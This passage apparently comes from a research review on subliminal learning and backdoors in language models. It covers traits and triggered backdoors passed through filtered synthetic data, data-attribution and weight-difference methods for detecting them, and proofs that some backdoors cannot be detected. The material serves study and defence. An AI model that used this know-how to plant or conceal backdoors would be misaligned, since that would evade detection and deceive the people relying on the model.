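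Most of the traits in this research are general preferences with no trigger, so they are not backdoors, but they show that a content filter may have little to detect. Gisler and colleagues had an animal-loving version of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded every paraphrase that a second model judged unfaithful or that contained a telltale word. Training a model on the rest raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral model. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the rise was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

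In these experiments, all the training examples came from the teacher, so the poisoning rate was effectively 100%, but someone reading the data would still have found nothing wrong. Records of where the data came from are more promising, because subliminal learning works best when teacher and student share a base model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model wrote each synthetic example.

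A backdoor can pass between models in the same way, though less reliably. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) started from teacher models that answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained on about 90,000 number sequences from a teacher answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never did so for other prompts. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. A student that saw only the numbers needed 50 times as many sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

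### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Data attribution scores training examples by their effect on the model and ignores what they seem to be about. Gradient-based versions compare gradients, as in the earlier argument about when clean training affects a sleeper agent. A common score is

score(z) = g(z) · H⁻¹ · g(q)

where g(z) is the gradient for training example z, g(q) is the gradient for the unwanted answer, and the matrix H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the model is in each direction.

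*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on number sequences that passed on a preference for an animal. The tests covered three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and three animals for each. In the most successful case, a Qwen model and a preference for dogs, training on the highest-scoring 30% of examples produced as strong a preference as training on the full set. Training on the lowest-scoring examples left the model with a weaker preference for dogs than it had before training. The same method on the same model separated the examples much less well for elephants.

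To compare methods, the team trained one model on the highest-scoring tenth of the data and another on the lowest. They then divided the difference between the two models by the effect of training on all the data. A value of 1 means the difference was as large as that effect, and 0 means the ranking was useless. The most reliable method, EK-FAC, which approximates the score above, reached between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked single tokens. When it ranked whole examples, its result was indistinguishable from zero in three of the nine cases. The two simpler methods had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

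Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for the differences. A rival technique that compares the outputs of several teachers usually did better on single tokens, but it needs teachers with other preferences, which a defender would rarely have. Every example came from the biased teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether attribution could find a few such examples in a mostly clean dataset.

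Attribution also starts from a known behaviour, so tracing a backdoor requires a prompt that contains the trigger. With such a prompt, the search can be very accurate. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), a method that used the model's internal representations identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly in a set of 5,000, of which 5% were poisoned. The purely gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

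Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a way to find a subliminal trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a parameter change common to all the copies. The trait should be much the same across datasets, even though what the copies learn about each task varies. Exaggerating the shared change made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. The method always returns some direction of change, whether or not a trait exists, so a person has to interpret it. The researchers tested the method on animal preferences, but a backdoor might stay hidden in this test because ordinary prompts would not activate it.

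### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor can be undetectable for reasons unrelated to the rarity of poisoned examples. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a classifier's training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For two simple kinds of model, this is true even if the inspector has the complete model and all its training data, which contain no poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable.

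*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes that building a detector that works against every possible backdoor is infeasible for all but the smallest datasets. Practical detectors avoid this limit by assuming something about the attack, and they can fail when the assumption is wrong.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more hopeful result for poisoned data. If a model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of its training examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. The proof covers reconstructing the rule, not spotting poisoned documents, and it assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs. When poison is rare, collecting that set may be the hardest part.
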